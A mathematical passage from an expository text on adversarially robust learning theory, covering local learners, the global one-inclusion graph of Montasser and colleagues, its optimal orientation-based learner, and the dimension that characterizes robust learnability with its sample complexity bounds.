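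Minimizing the out-degree does not help, because out-degree does not measure robustness. If a learner copies the label of the nearest training point, its orientation can have out-degree 2. This happens when two points lie close together on opposite sides of the true threshold, so the learner mislabels each point when that point is left out. But on the distribution above, the learner's robust risk tends to zero as n grows, because its boundary settles near 0.5.

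Montasser and colleagues also point out that the learner's predictions can be inconsistent across perturbations. The graph depends on the test input, so two perturbations of the same instance give different graphs, each with its own orientation. Suppose the training points are 0.2, with label −1, and 0.8, with label +1. On the points 0.2, 0.45 and 0.8, the learner may direct the whole path towards (+, +, +), which assigns +1 to 0.45. On 0.2, 0.55 and 0.8, it may direct the path towards (−, −, −), which assigns −1 to 0.55. Both orientations have out-degree 1. But an adversary that moves points by up to 0.1 can turn 0.5 into either 0.45 or 0.55, so the learner makes a robust error on 0.5 whatever its true label is.

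This inconsistency never shows up in ordinary learning, because the learner labels only one test point. In robust learning, even if the learner had only a 1% chance of mislabeling each perturbation of x, an adversary with a hundred perturbations might always find a mistake.

### Local learners

Knowing which instances the adversary could have turned into z helps a learner label z robustly. Most of these instances may lie outside the training sample. Many robust learners do not use this information, but Montasser and colleagues proved that some problems cannot be solved without it.

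They call a learner local if it has full access to the class H but has access to the perturbation map U only at its training points. It takes a list of triples (x_i, y_i, U(x_i)) and outputs a predictor. RERM is local because it checks hypotheses only against the perturbation sets of the training examples. Adversarial training is local because it alters only training examples. The improper learner that Montasser and colleagues proposed in 2019 is also local, since it outputs a majority vote over hypotheses selected using the training points and their perturbation sets.

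Randomized smoothing, a practical defence that Cohen and colleagues published in 2019, labels an input by running an underlying classifier on many copies of it with random noise added and taking the most common output. This uses the perturbation set at prediction time, so the method is not local.

The 2022 theorem gives a single class H on which every local learner fails. For each local learner and each sample size m, there is a perturbation map U for which the learner's expected robust risk is at least 1/6 on some robustly realizable distribution. Yet a learner that knows U can learn H robustly without any examples.

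The construction uses an infinite row of blocks, each with three points in the plane: x_n⁺ = (n, 1), x_n⁻ = (n, −1) and z_n = (n, 0), for n = 1, 2, …. Every hypothesis in H assigns +1 to x_n⁺ and −1 to x_n⁻, and H contains one hypothesis for every way of labelling all the points z_n.

A coin flip for each block determines the perturbation map:

- With heads, the adversary can move x_n⁺ to z_n but cannot move x_n⁻. The correct label for z_n is +1.
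- With tails, the adversary can move x_n⁻ to z_n but cannot move x_n⁺. The correct label for z_n is −1.

In both cases, U(z_n) contains all three points of the block. No hypothesis is constant on these points, so z_n never occurs as an unaltered instance in a robustly realizable distribution.

Here the correct label of z_n depends only on U, whereas in the pairs of touching intervals for which VC_U(H) fails, the correct label of a meeting point depends on which instance occurs.

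Let the distribution be uniform over the 6m examples (x_n⁺, +1) and (x_n⁻, −1) from the first 3m blocks. For any outcome of the coin flips, the hypothesis that gives every z_n its correct label has robust risk zero.

A sample of m examples reaches at most m of the 3m blocks, so a new test example comes from an unseen block with probability at least 2/3. A local learner has no information about the coin flip in such a block. Suppose it assigns +1 to z_n. With probability 1/2 the coin came up tails, and this label is wrong. The mistake matters only if the test example is (x_n⁻, −1), since only then can the adversary reach z_n, and this happens half the time. The guess therefore costs 1/4 on average, and by symmetry the same is true if the learner assigns −1. The expected robust risk is at least

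2/3 · 1/4 = 1/6.

This is an average over coin flips, so at least one fixed perturbation map gives the learner an expected robust risk of 1/6 or more. The map has to depend on the learner, because for any single map, some local learner could have the right labels built in and output them without using its training examples.

A learner that knows U can check, for each n, whether z_n belongs to U(x_n⁺) or to U(x_n⁻) and assign the matching label. The resulting predictor has zero robust risk on every robustly realizable distribution. Montasser and colleagues built the global one-inclusion graph to take all of U into account. For this problem, their graph has no edges, so the learner never has to choose between two possible labels.

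The class in this theorem has infinite VC dimension, because its hypotheses label the middle points in every possible way. Any class on which every local learner fails must have infinite VC dimension, since the 2019 learner is local and succeeds for every class of finite VC dimension. The bagging method behind Montasser's 2026 result, a majority vote of RERM predictors trained on random resamples of the data, is also local. Local learners are therefore enough to settle the uniform question for classes of finite VC dimension, but not the fixed-pair question in general.

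The theorem also relies on perturbation sets that vary unpredictably from block to block. In the usual model of image attacks, U(x) is a ball of the same radius around every x. A learner that knows this can infer the whole map from one perturbation set. The lower bound therefore does not show that adversarial training is suboptimal against such attacks.

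## The global one-inclusion graph and its optimal learner

In 2022, Montasser and colleagues kept the idea of predicting from an oriented graph but changed the graph. The vertices of a classical one-inclusion graph are labellings of n particular points, so the learner can build it only after the test input arrives. The global one-inclusion graph depends only on the class H, the perturbation map U and a dataset size n. Its vertices are whole labelled datasets, and the learner can choose a direction for every edge before it sees any examples. The learner therefore uses the same graph and orientation for every perturbation of an instance.

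### Datasets as vertices

A collection of n labelled examples is a vertex if it is robustly realizable, meaning that a single hypothesis in H assigns y to every point of U(x) for every example (x, y) in the collection. The order of the examples does not matter, and an example may occur more than once.

An edge joins two vertices if they share n − 1 examples and the remaining examples, (x, y) in one dataset and (x̃, ỹ) in the other, meet two conditions:

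- The labels y and ỹ are opposite.
- The sets U(x) and U(x̃) have a point z in common.

The edge carries z as its label. If U(x) and U(x̃) share several points, the graph has a separate edge for each of them.

An edge represents a choice that a learner may face. Suppose the learner trains on the n − 1 shared examples and then receives z. The adversary may have produced z by perturbing either x or x̃. Both are consistent with the training data, but they require opposite labels for z.

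Consider thresholds on the real line with an adversary that moves points by up to 0.1, and let n = 2. The dataset {(0.2, −1), (0.8, +1)} is a vertex because any threshold above 0.3 and up to 0.7 is robustly correct on it. The dataset {(0.2, −1), (0.35, +1)} is not a vertex, because the adversary can move either point to 0.3, and no hypothesis can give 0.3 both labels.

The dataset {(0.2, −1), (0.65, −1)} is also a vertex. It shares (0.2, −1) with the first dataset, and the remaining examples, (0.8, +1) and (0.65, −1), have opposite labels. Their perturbation sets overlap between 0.7 and 0.75, so the graph has one edge between the two datasets for each z in that interval. More generally, when every U(x) is a ball of radius γ, the instances that share a perturbation with x form a ball of radius 2γ around x, as Montasser notes in his 2023 thesis.

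If the adversary cannot change anything, an edge joins two datasets only when they contain the same n points and differ in one label. The global graph is then the disjoint union of the classical graphs for all choices of n points. If U(x) is instead the whole instance space, a hypothesis that is robustly correct on one example must be constant. For n at least 2, the examples that two datasets share therefore determine the label of the remaining one, so the graph has no edges.

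### Why the degree counts examples

An orientation directs each edge towards one of its two datasets. Each edge of a dataset replaces one of its examples. The dataset's adversarial degree is the number of examples replaced by at least one edge, and its adversarial out-degree is the number replaced by at least one outgoing edge. Both lie between 0 and n.

Counting edges instead would give useless values. In the dataset {(0.2, −1), (0.8, +1)}, we can replace (0.8, +1) with (x̃, −1) for any x̃ from 0.6 to 1, and most of these replacements share infinitely many perturbations with 0.8, so a single example has infinitely many edges. But a learner that trains on (0.2, −1) and is tested on 0.8 can make at most one robust error. Mislabelling one point of U(0.8) causes that error, and mislabelling more points does not add another. In the classical graph, each point of a labelling has at most one edge,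 so the distinction does not arise.

The new count also records the inconsistency that went unnoticed in the classical graphs. Take the training points 0.2, with label −1, and 0.8, with label +1, and an unseen instance 0.5. The two possible datasets are

- {(0.2, −1), (0.5, +1), (0.8, +1)}
- {(0.2, −1), (0.5, −1), (0.8, +1)}

with one edge between them for each z from 0.4 to 0.6. Suppose the edge labelled 0.45 points to the first dataset and the edge labelled 0.55 points to the second. Then each dataset has an outgoing edge at its middle example, and the adversarial out-degree of each one includes it. An orientation may still treat two perturbations of 0.5 differently, but the count now charges it for doing so.

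### Robustly shattered points form a cube

For example, the touching-intervals class robustly shatters the points 1 and 11, using the examples (0, +1) and (2, −1) for the point 1, and (10, +1) and (12, −1) for the point 11. Choosing one example from each pair gives four possible datasets of size 2, all of which are robustly realizable.

Two of these datasets have an edge between them if they differ in exactly one choice, so the four form a cycle. If all four edges point the same way around the cycle, each dataset has one outgoing edge:

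| Dataset | Edge points to | Label of the edge | Example that the learner gets wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| {(0, +1), (10, +1)} | {(0, +1), (12, −1)} | 11 | (10, +1) |
| {(0, +1), (12, −1)} | {(2, −1), (12, −1)} | 1 | (0, +1) |
| {(2, −1), (12, −1)} | {(2, −1), (10, +1)} | 11 | (12, −1) |
| {(2, −1), (10, +1)} | {(0, +1), (10, +1)} | 1 | (2, −1) |

In the first row, a learner that has seen only (0, +1) and receives the input 11 follows the edge and predicts −1. This prediction is wrong if the hidden example is (10, +1). No orientation can bring every out-degree below 1, because each of the four edges must leave one of the four datasets.

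The same construction works for any k robustly shattered points z_1, …, z_k. Each labelling y_1, …, y_k gives a dataset that contains (x_i⁺, +1) where y_i = +1 and (x_i⁻, −1) where y_i = −1. Montasser and colleagues point out that these 2^k datasets form a k-dimensional cube inside the global graph, in which each dataset has k neighbours, one for each label that can be flipped.

The cube has k · 2^(k−1) edges if we keep only those labelled z_1, …, z_k, and each edge leaves exactly one dataset. Each example in a dataset has exactly one of these edges, so here the adversarial out-degree is simply the number of outgoing edges. Under every orientation its average is

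k · 2^(k−1) / 2^k = k/2,

and some dataset must have an out-degree of at least k/2. When x_i⁺ and x_i⁻ share more points than z_i, the graph has further edges, but these can only raise the out-degree. Without them, k/2 is achievable for every even k: a closed walk that uses each edge once leaves every dataset exactly as often as it enters it.

### From an orientation to a learner

Suppose the learner has n − 1 training examples S and receives an input z. Call a vertex a completion if it consists of S and one further example (x, y) for which z belongs to U(x). Each completion is a possible account of the test, in which the adversary started from x and the correct label is y. Given an orientation, the learner predicts as follows:

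1. Collect all completions whose added example has label +1, and all completions whose added example has label −1.
2. If only one of these two collections has any members, predict its label.
3. If both have members, consider the edges labelled z between them. If some completion has all of these edges pointing towards it, predict the label of its added example.
4. In every remaining case, predict +1.

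The third step could only go wrong if it gave both answers at once. A positive completion adds (x, +1) and a negative completion adds (x̃, −1), where z lies in both U(x) and U(x̃). The two completions share the n − 1 training examples and their remaining labels are opposite, so an edge labelled z joins them. This holds for every such pair, so the edges labelled z form a complete bipartite graph between the positive and negative completions. If a positive and a negative completion both had all their edges pointing inwards, the edge between them would have to point in both directions, which is impossible.

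There may be no completion that wins in this way. With two positive and two negative completions, for example, the four edges between them may form a directed cycle, so every completion has an outgoing edge. The learner then predicts +1 by default. If that is wrong, the true dataset is one of the negative completions, and its adversarial out-degree already includes the test example.

The procedure assigns a label to every possible z, so it defines a complete predictor. This predictor need not belong to H, so the learner is improper.

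### The out-degree bounds the robust risk

Let E_n(A) be the expected robust risk of a learner A with n training examples, on the robustly realizable distribution that is worst for it. For the learner A_O that follows an orientation O of the graph on datasets of size n, Montasser and colleagues prove that

E_{n−1}(A_O) ≤ (largest adversarial out-degree under O) / n.

The proof starts with a robustly realizable dataset v of n examples, which is therefore a vertex. Suppose an example (x, y) in v has no outgoing edges, the learner trains on the other n − 1 examples, and the adversary picks any z in U(x). Then v is one of the completions with label y. If no completion has the opposite label, the learner predicts y. Otherwise, an edge labelled z joins v to each completion with the opposite label. These edges belong to (x, y), which has no outgoing edges, so they all point towards v and the learner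 again predicts y.

The argument works for every z in U(x) with the same training data, so the learner is robustly correct on (x, y). It can make a leave-one-out robust error only on examples with an outgoing edge, and the number of such examples is the adversarial out-degree of v. The learner may make fewer errors than this, because even when v has an outgoing edge, another completion with the same label can produce the correct prediction. Montasser and colleagues write an equality here, but the theorem needs only the inequality.

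Exchangeability extends this bound from one dataset to a distribution, as in the classical graph without an adversary. With probability 1, n independent draws from a robustly realizable distribution form a vertex, so the chance of a robust error on a randomly hidden example is at most the largest adversarial out-degree divided by n.

With an adversary, this step fails for the classical graph because that graph is built using the input z. With the global graph, the training examples alone determine the predictor. The adversary searches U(x) for a mistake only after the predictor is fixed, and the definition of a robust error already includes that search. All n instances come from the distribution.

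Thresholds show the difference. Suppose we direct every edge towards the dataset with more positive labels, as in the classical rule that had robust risk of at least one sixth for every n. The learner now predicts +1 for z whenever a positive completion exists. Let a be the largest training point with label −1. A positive completion needs an instance within 0.1 of z and more than 0.2 above a, so one exists exactly when z > a + 0.1.

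The classical rule placed its boundary at a, within the adversary's reach, but the global rule places it at a + 0.1. A robust error can then occur only on a negative instance above a. In any dataset, only the largest negative instance can have an outgoing edge, so the adversarial out-degree is at most 1. With 99 training examples, the expected robust risk is therefore at most 1/100.

### From a learner to an orientation

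The bound above implies that an orientation with low adversarial out-degree gives a learner with low robust error. Montasser and colleagues also prove a converse, to show that the best orientation gives a nearly optimal learner: every learner A yields an orientation of the graph on datasets of size 2n whose adversarial out-degree is at most 8n · E_n(A).

Let v be a vertex with examples (x_1, y_1), …, (x_2n, y_2n), and let P_v be the uniform distribution over them. P_v is robustly realizable because v is, so the guarantee of the learner A applies to it. Train A on n independent draws from P_v. For each t, let p_t(v) be the probability that A makes a robust error on (x_t, y_t), given that this example is not among the draws.

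If p_t(v) is below 1/2, A usually gets the example right without having seen it, so we direct all edges at this example towards v. An edge can have either direction if this rule applies at neither of its ends.

The rule would fail if it required an edge to point towards both of its ends. This cannot happen. Suppose an edge labelled z_0 joins v, which contains (x, +1), to u, which contains (x̃, −1) instead and shares the other 2n − 1 examples. Conditional on missing (x, +1), draws from P_v are uniform over the shared examples, as are draws from P_u conditional on missing (x̃, −1). A therefore receives training data with the same distribution in both cases, so it assigns +1 to z_0 with the same probability q.

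For v, the prediction −1 is a mistake, so A errs on (x, +1) with probability at least 1 − q. For u, the prediction +1 is a mistake, so A errs on (x̃, −1) with probability at least q. The two error probabilities add up to at least 1, so they cannot both be below 1/2. This holds for every learner, because z_0 and the shared examples are the same at both ends of the edge.

Next, count the examples in v with outgoing edges. A repeated example has no edges, since changing one copy would contradict the other, so only examples that occur once matter. The bound takes three steps:

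1. An example can have an outgoing edge only if p_t(v) is at least 1/2. The number of such examples is at most twice the sum of all the p_t(v).
2. The n draws miss a given example with probability (1 − 1/(2n))^n, which is at least 1/2. So p_t(v) is at most twice the overall probability that A makes a robust error on example t.
3. Summed over the 2n examples, these overall probabilities equal 2n times the expected robust risk of A on P_v, which is at most E_n(A).

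Multiplying the factors gives

adversarial out-degree of v ≤ 2 · 2 · 2n · E_n(A) = 8n · E_n(A).

If H robustly shatters 2n points, the graph contains a cube, and every orientation gives some dataset an out-degree of at least n. The general bound then implies that E_n(A) is at least 1/8 for every learner A, while the coin-flip argument gives 1/4. The general bound is weaker by a factor of 2 here, but it applies to every graph, including those that contain no large cube.

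### The optimality theorem

Let O* be an orientation of the graph on datasets of size 2n that minimizes the largest adversarial out-degree. Such an orientation exists even if the graph is infinite, because the largest out-degree is a whole number between 0 and 2n. Let G be the learner that follows O*. It takes 2n − 1 training examples.

For any other learner A, the largest out-degree under O* is at most the largest out-degree under the orientation that A yields. The two bounds therefore combine to

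E_{2n−1}(G) ≤ (largest out-degree under O*) / 2n ≤ 8n · E_n(A) / 2n = 4 · E_n(A).

With 2n − 1 examples, G's expected robust risk is at most four times what any learner can guarantee with n. If the best learner needs 1,000 examples to guarantee an expected robust risk of 0.25%, G reaches 1% with at most 1,999. If the best learner needs a number of examples proportional to 1/ε to guarantee an expected robust risk of ε, G needs at most about eight times as many for the same ε.

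The proof doubles the sample only for convenience. If we use datasets of size n + 1 instead of 2n, the n draws miss a given example with probability (n/(n + 1))^n, which is at least 1/e. The same steps then give a learner that uses n examples and has at most 2e, or about 5.4, times the best possible risk.

The theorem also limits how quickly robust risk can fall. If the graph on datasets of size 2n has any edge, every orientation gives some vertex an out-degree of at least 1, so every learner has E_n(A) ≥ 1/(8n). If the graph has no edges, G makes no robust errors with 2n − 1 examples. Expected robust risk on the worst distribution therefore cannot stay positive while falling like 1/n².

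In *Optimal Learners for Multiclass Problems* (2014), Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz proved an earlier result of this kind for more than two labels and no adversary. They showed that a one-inclusion learner with the smallest possible out-degree is optimal up to a factor of 2 in the transductive model, where the learner knows all the points in advance and all their labels except one. Their lower bound uses random labellings from the class, whereas the robust proof uses an arbitrary learner to direct the edges.

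### What "optimal" means

Hanneke and Shaeiri describe G as minimax-optimal for each pair of H and U. This means that when each learner is judged on the distribution where it does worst, G comes within a constant factor of the best learner. Another learner may still do far better than G on a particular distribution. The guarantee covers only the realizable setting, since the graph contains only robustly realizable datasets.

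The theorem also concerns the risk averaged over training samples. The classical graph is the special case U(x) = {x}, so the orientation of Aden-Ali and colleagues that concentrates the learner's errors on rare training samples applies here too. Its largest out-degree is 1, the smallest possible for their class, so O* may be that orientation. A high-probability guarantee therefore needs another step, such as the sample splitting that fixes the classical learner.

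G also needs access to all of U. To find the completions, it needs every instance that the adversary could have turned into z, including instances outside the training sample. G is therefore not a local learner, so the lower bound for local learners does not apply to it.

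## The dimension that decides robust learnability

The optimality theorem compares the learner G with other learners but does not establish whether any of them succeeds. That depends on how the smallest achievable out-degree grows with the dataset size n. The best expected robust risk is within a constant factor of this out-degree divided by n, so a class is robustly learnable exactly when the ratio tends to zero. Montasser and colleagues showed in 2022 that it is enough for the ratio to stay below 1/3 from some dataset size on. Their dimension identifies the dataset size beyond which this holds.

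### Definition

The dimension 𝔇_U(H) is the largest n for which the global one-inclusion graph on datasets of size n has a finite subgraph with this property:

under every orientation of the subgraph, some dataset has adversarial out-degree at least n/3.

A finite subgraph consists of finitely many datasets and finitely many of the edges between them. The dimension is infinite if the property holds for arbitrarily large n, and we set it to 0 if the property holds for no n.

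If n = 9, for example, the property means that however we orient the edges, some dataset has outgoing edges at three or more of its nine examples. A learner that follows the orientation may then make a robust error on each of those examples when it trains on the other eight.

Replacing 1/3 with any other fixed fraction strictly between 0 and 1/2 would give a dimension with the same properties, up to constant factors. The fraction must be below 1/2 because the proof of the upper bound starts from a learner that does better than guessing.

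### Values in particular cases

When H contains all functions and U(x) = X, the dimension is 1. On datasets of size 1, an edge joins {(x, +1)} to {(x̃, −1)}, and one of the two must have out-degree 1. On larger datasets the graph has no edges.

The dimension 𝔇_U(H) is at least the robust shattering dimension dim_U(H). If H robustly shatters k points, the corresponding cube is a finite subgraph on datasets of size k. In every orientation of this cube, some dataset has out-degree at least k/2, which is more than k/3, so 𝔇_U(H) is at least k.

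Without an adversary, U(x) = {x} and the dimension lies between d and 3d, where d is the VC dimension of H. The lower bound follows from the same cube argument, because robust shattering is now ordinary shattering. For the upper bound, the global graph splits into classical one-inclusion graphs, and Haussler and colleagues oriented each of these with out-degree at most d. If n is above 3d, this out-degree is below n/3, so the property fails.

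Both ends of this range occur. If X is a single point and H contains both labellings of it, the VC dimension and 𝔇_U(H) are both 1. Thresholds on the line also have VC dimension 1, but their 𝔇_U(H) is 3. Their graph has edges on datasets of size 3, so any orientation gives some dataset an out-degree of at least 1 = 3/3. For every n, some orientation keeps all out-degrees at most 1, which is less than n/3 when n ≥ 4.

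The table gives the dimension for other examples from earlier sections.

| Class and adversary | 𝔇_U(H) | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds, points move by up to 0.1 | 3 | The graph has edges on datasets of size 3, and out-degree 1 is achievable for every n |
| Homogeneous halfspaces with d protected features | Between d and 3d | H robustly shatters d points, and out-degree d is achievable for every n |
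| The class that defeats proper learners | 0 | Robustly realizable datasets contain only +1 labels, so the graph has no edges |
| The class and maps that defeat local learners | 0 | The map determines the label of every z_n, so the graph has no edges |
| Touching intervals | Infinite | H robustly shatters any number of meeting points |

### The two theorems

Montasser and colleagues proved that H is robustly learnable with respect to U if and only if the dimension 𝔇_U(H) is finite. They also proved a quantitative theorem about this dimension.

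The quantitative theorem bounds the sample complexity in the realizable setting. With 𝔇 short for 𝔇_U(H), the number of examples needed for robust risk ε with probability at least 1 − δ is at least of order

𝔇/ε

and at most of order

(𝔇/ε) · log²(𝔇/ε) + log(1/δ)/ε.

The lower bound has one exception at very small dimensions, which appears in its proof below.

The gap between the earlier bounds could be infinite. For halfspaces with d protected features, the 2019 lower bound was of order d/ε, while the 2019 upper bound was infinite because it depended on the VC dimension, which is infinite for this class. The new bounds differ by at most a squared logarithm for every class and every adversary.

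### A learner with risk below 1/3

For the upper bound, suppose the dimension D is finite, and consider the graph on datasets of size D + 1. By definition, each of its finite subgraphs has an orientation in which every out-degree is below (D + 1)/3. But the learner must use a single orientation of the whole graph, and the graph is usually infinite. We cannot simply merge the orientations of the finite subgraphs, because they may direct the same edge differently.

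Montasser and colleagues close this gap with Rado's selection principle, which Richard Rado published in 1949. Suppose we have a collection of finite, nonempty sets and, for every finite part A of the collection, a function f_A that picks one element from each set in A. Then there is a single function f that picks one element from each set in the whole collection, such that for every finite part A, there is a finite part B containing A where f agrees with f_B on A.

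Here each set in the collection is an edge, its two elements are the datasets at its ends, and choosing an element means directing the edge. The principle therefore turns the orientations of finite subgraphs into one orientation f of the whole graph. We must still check that f keeps every out-degree below (D + 1)/3.

Suppose some dataset v had a larger out-degree under f. Then at least (D + 1)/3 of its examples would have outgoing edges. Choosing one such edge for each of these examples gives a set A of at most D + 1 edges, even if v has infinitely many edges. By Rado's principle, f agrees on A with the orientation f_B of some finite subgraph. But then v has out-degree at least (D + 1)/3 under f_B as well, which contradicts the choice of f_B.

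The argument works because any violation of the bound can be detected from finitely many edges. It proves that a good orientation exists but doesn't show how to find one.

The learner that follows f trains on D examples. Its expected robust risk is at most the largest out-degree under f divided by D + 1, so it is below 1/3 on every robustly realizable distribution.

### Boosting on the robust loss

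For every n above D, the definition guarantees only that some orientation has out-degree below n/3. Training the same kind of learner on more examples therefore leaves the bound on the risk at 1/3.

Montasser and colleagues reduce the risk by boosting, a method that combines many weak predictors into an accurate majority vote. The learner with risk below 1/3 serves as the weak learner. Ordinary boosting gives more weight to examples that earlier predictors mislabelled, whereas here the weights depend on robust errors. Given m training examples, the algorithm works as follows:

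1. Give every training example the same weight, with a total weight of 1.
2. Find D training examples, possibly with repetitions, from which the weak learner produces a predictor whose robust errors carry at most 1/3 of the total weight.
3. Multiply the weight of each example that this predictor gets robustly right by e^(−1/4), which is about 0.78. Then rescale the weights so that they add up to 1 again.
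4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for T rounds, where T is 1 + 48 ln m, rounded up, and output the majority vote of the T predictors.

Step 2 is always possible. The weights define a probability distribution on the training sample, and this distribution is robustly realizable because the sample is. If we drew D examples from it, the weak learner's expected robust risk would be below 1/3, so some draw gives a predictor with robust risk at most 1/3.

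To see why the vote succeeds, leave out the rescaling and follow the total weight. In each round, at least 2/3 of the weight shrinks by the factor 0.78, so the total falls to at most 0.853 of its previous value. After T rounds it is at most 0.853^T. An example that c of the T predictors got robustly right still has weight e^(−c/4)/m, which cannot exceed the total. Taking logarithms gives

c/T ≥ 0.638 − 4 ln m / T.

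Since T is more than 48 ln m, the last term is below 1/12, so more than 55% of the predictors are robustly correct on each training example. At every point z of U(x), these predictors all give the label y and outvote the rest. The majority vote therefore makes no robust error on the training sample. With 10,000 training examples, the algorithm needs 444 predictors.

### Compression and the two logarithms

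A compression argument shows that the majority vote does well on new examples, which an improper learner can fail to do even when it fits its training sample perfectly. In a sample compression scheme, you can reconstruct the whole predictor from a short list of training examples. Each of the T predictors in the vote depends on only D training examples, so an ordered list of k = D · T training examples determines the vote.

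Fix k positions in the training sample, and let the examples in those positions determine a predictor. The other m − k examples are independent of it, so the classical calculation for finite classes applies, with the m^k possible lists of positions in place of the hypotheses. With probability at least 1 − δ, every such predictor that makes no robust errors on the sample has robust risk at most

(k ln m + ln(1/δ)) / (m − k).

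The number of boosting rounds grows with log m, so k is of order D log m. The factor ln m in the formula comes from counting the lists, since each of the k positions can be any of m. Together they give a robust risk of order

(D log² m + log(1/δ)) / m,

and solving for m gives the upper bound in the theorem.

The bound can be much larger than the achievable risk. For thresholds with D = 3 and a million training examples, it guarantees a robust risk of at most about 2.8% with probability 95%. A learner that follows an orientation with out-degree 1 on datasets of that size has an expected robust risk of at most 0.0001%.

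### The lower bound

The lower bound shows that learning a class with a large dimension requires many examples. Like the proof for the robust shattering dimension, its proof uses a distribution with one common example and many rare ones. In place of a cube, it uses a finite subgraph that is hard to orient, which exists by the definition of the dimension. Any learner gives an orientation of this subgraph.

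Suppose the dimension N is finite and at least 4. Take a finite subgraph on datasets of size N that has the defining property, and fix an order on its examples. In each dataset v, call the example that comes first in this order common and the others rare. The distribution P_v puts probability 1 − ε on the common example and splits the remaining ε evenly among the N − 1 rare ones.

Train any learner A on m draws from P_v. For each rare example t, let p_t be the probability that A makes a robust error on t, given that t is not among the draws. If p_t is below 1/2, direct all edges at t towards v. The remaining edges may point either way.

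As in the proof of the optimality theorem, the rule never requires an edge to point towards both ends. The argument requires A's training data to have the same distribution at both ends, given that the draws miss the differing example. The fixed order ensures this. If the rule applies at both ends, the differing example is rare in both datasets, so the common example is one of the shared ones and is the same in both.

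The next step is to bound the out-degree of v:

1. Only the common example and rare examples with p_t ≥ 1/2 can have outgoing edges. The out-degree is therefore at most 1 plus twice the sum of the p_t.
2. The m draws miss a given rare example with probability at least 1 − mε/(N − 1). This is at least 1/2 if m is at most (N − 1)/(2ε).
3. To obtain p_t, we divide the probability that A misses t and errs on it by the probability that A misses t. So p_t is at most twice the overall probability of a robust error on t.
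4. Each rare example has probability ε/(N − 1), so the overall error probabilities add up to at most (N − 1)/ε times the expected robust risk on P_v.

With E_m(A) as before for the expected robust risk of A on its worst distribution, this gives

out-degree of v ≤ 1 + 4 · (N − 1)/ε · E_m(A).

By definition, some dataset has an out-degree of at least N/3, rounded up. Rearranging gives

E_m(A) ≥ ε/20

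for every N ≥ 4 and every m up to (N − 1)/(2ε). The constant rises towards 1/12 as N grows.

When ε = 0.2, for example, a learner needs more than 2.5 · (N − 1) examples to bring its expected robust risk below 1%. High-probability guarantees require the same order of examples. Suppose a learner with too few examples kept its risk at or below ε/40 with probability above 39/40. The rare examples contribute at most ε to the risk, so their expected contribution would be less than ε/40 + ε/40 = ε/20, which the proof rules out.

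Montasser and colleagues state the bound as ε/6 instead of ε/20. In step 3, both the preprint and the conference version multiply by the probability of missing an example when they should divide by it. Correcting this makes the constant smaller but leaves the order 𝔇/ε unchanged.

If the dimension is infinite, the property holds for arbitrarily large N. With ε = 1/2, the argument applies to every m up to N − 1, so the expected robust risk is at least 1/40 for every sample size. Therefore no learner succeeds, which completes the proof that H is robustly learnable if and only if its dimension is finite.

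### Small dimensions

The proof requires a dimension of at least 4. The common example may itself have an outgoing edge, so the argument works only if some dataset has out-degree at least 2.

The bound itself is false at dimension 1. When H contains all functions and U(x) = X, one example is enough for every ε, while 𝔇/ε = 1/ε grows without limit as ε approaches 0.

The dimension is never 2. If the graph has an edge between two datasets of size 2, we can repeat their shared example to get an edge between two datasets of size 3, so the dimension is at least 3.

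At dimension 3, the lower bound follows from a direct argument instead. Given two datasets joined by an edge, the distribution can put probability 1 − ε on an example they share and ε on one of the two examples that differ. A learner that has seen only the shared example has to guess the label of the perturbation common to the two differing examples, so it needs on the order of 1/ε examples to have a good chance of seeing the rare one. The lower bound therefore holds for every dimension except 1.

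### Bounding the dimension from above

We can show that the dimension is at least n by exhibiting one finite subgraph, but to show that it is at most n, we have to rule out all finite subgraphs on all larger datasets. We can do this with an explicit orientation, as we did for thresholds, or by finding a good learner.

Suppose a learner A has expected robust risk E_m(A) below 1/12 with m examples. For any N ≥ 2m, m uniform draws from a dataset of size N miss a given example with probability at least 1/2. By the counting argument, the graph then has an orientation with out-degree at most 4N · E_m(A), which is below N/3. Hence the dimension is less than 2m.

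For example, suppose the robust-loss class has VC dimension v ≥ 2. The bound of Cullina and colleagues then implies that RERM achieves risk below 1/12 with on the order of v log v examples, so 𝔇_U(H) is at most of order v log v. For halfspaces in p dimensions against the kind of bounded adversary they studied, v is p + 1, so 𝔇_U(H) is at most of order p log p. In 2026, Montasser proved the stronger result that 𝔇_U(H) is at most a constant times the VC dimension of H for every perturbation map.

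### What counts as a dimension

These results make 𝔇_U(H) look much like a sample complexity. If the dimension is D, some learner has expected robust risk below 1/3 with D examples, and every learner needs more than D/2 examples to get below 1/12. Unlike a sample complexity, 𝔇_U(H) is defined without reference to learners or distributions.

Ben-David and colleagues made this kind of requirement precise in 2019 in *Learnability Can Be Undecidable*, which also contains the learning problem that no VC-like dimension can characterize. As Montasser and colleagues restate it, a dimension is a function F that assigns each class H a whole number or infinity and has the finite character property. This means that whenever F(H) ≥ d, finitely many points and hypotheses are enough to demonstrate it. Formally, a logical formula expresses F(H) ≥ d, and each "for all" and "there exists" in it ranges over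 points of X or hypotheses in H, not over learners or distributions.

The VC dimension has this property, because d shattered points and 2^d hypotheses are enough, with d · 2^d labels to check.

For 𝔇_U(H), the demonstration is a finite subgraph. It lists some datasets, a robustly correct hypothesis for each of them, and a shared perturbation for each edge. Consider thresholds with an adversary that moves points by up to 0.1. The following two datasets demonstrate that the dimension is at least 3:

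- {(0, −1), (0.2, −1), (0.8, +1)}, on which the threshold 0.5 is robustly correct
- {(0, −1), (0.2, −1), (0.65, −1)}, on which the threshold 0.8 is robustly correct

The two datasets differ in one example, which is 0.8 in one and 0.65 in the other, with opposite labels. The adversary can move both points to 0.72, so one edge joins the datasets. Whichever way the edge points, one dataset has out-degree 1, which is a third of its size.

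The difficulty is in checking that a hypothesis is robustly correct. For the example (0.2, −1), we must know that the hypothesis assigns −1 to every point from 0.1 to 0.3. For a threshold, it is enough to check the point 0.3, but for an arbitrary hypothesis, no finite number of labels can confirm this. Montasser and colleagues point out that when U(x) is infinite, the labels h(x) at finitely many points provably do not suffice to verify that 𝔇_U(H) ≥ n.

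They therefore allow a stronger basic test, which checks whether a hypothesis h gives every point of U(x) the same label as the instance x. With this test, finitely many checks suffice again, and 𝔇_U(H) has the finite character property. But a single check may cover infinitely many points. The check is easy when h is a halfspace and U(x) is a ball of radius γ, because it only compares γ with the distance from x to the decision boundary. For other hypotheses, it may be as hard as finding the best attack.

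### The objection that the dimension is too complicated

Even for a finite subgraph, the definition refers to every orientation. A cube built from four robustly shattered points has 32 edges, so it has more than four billion orientations. The averaging argument avoids checking them one by one, but there may be no such argument for a subgraph with less symmetry.

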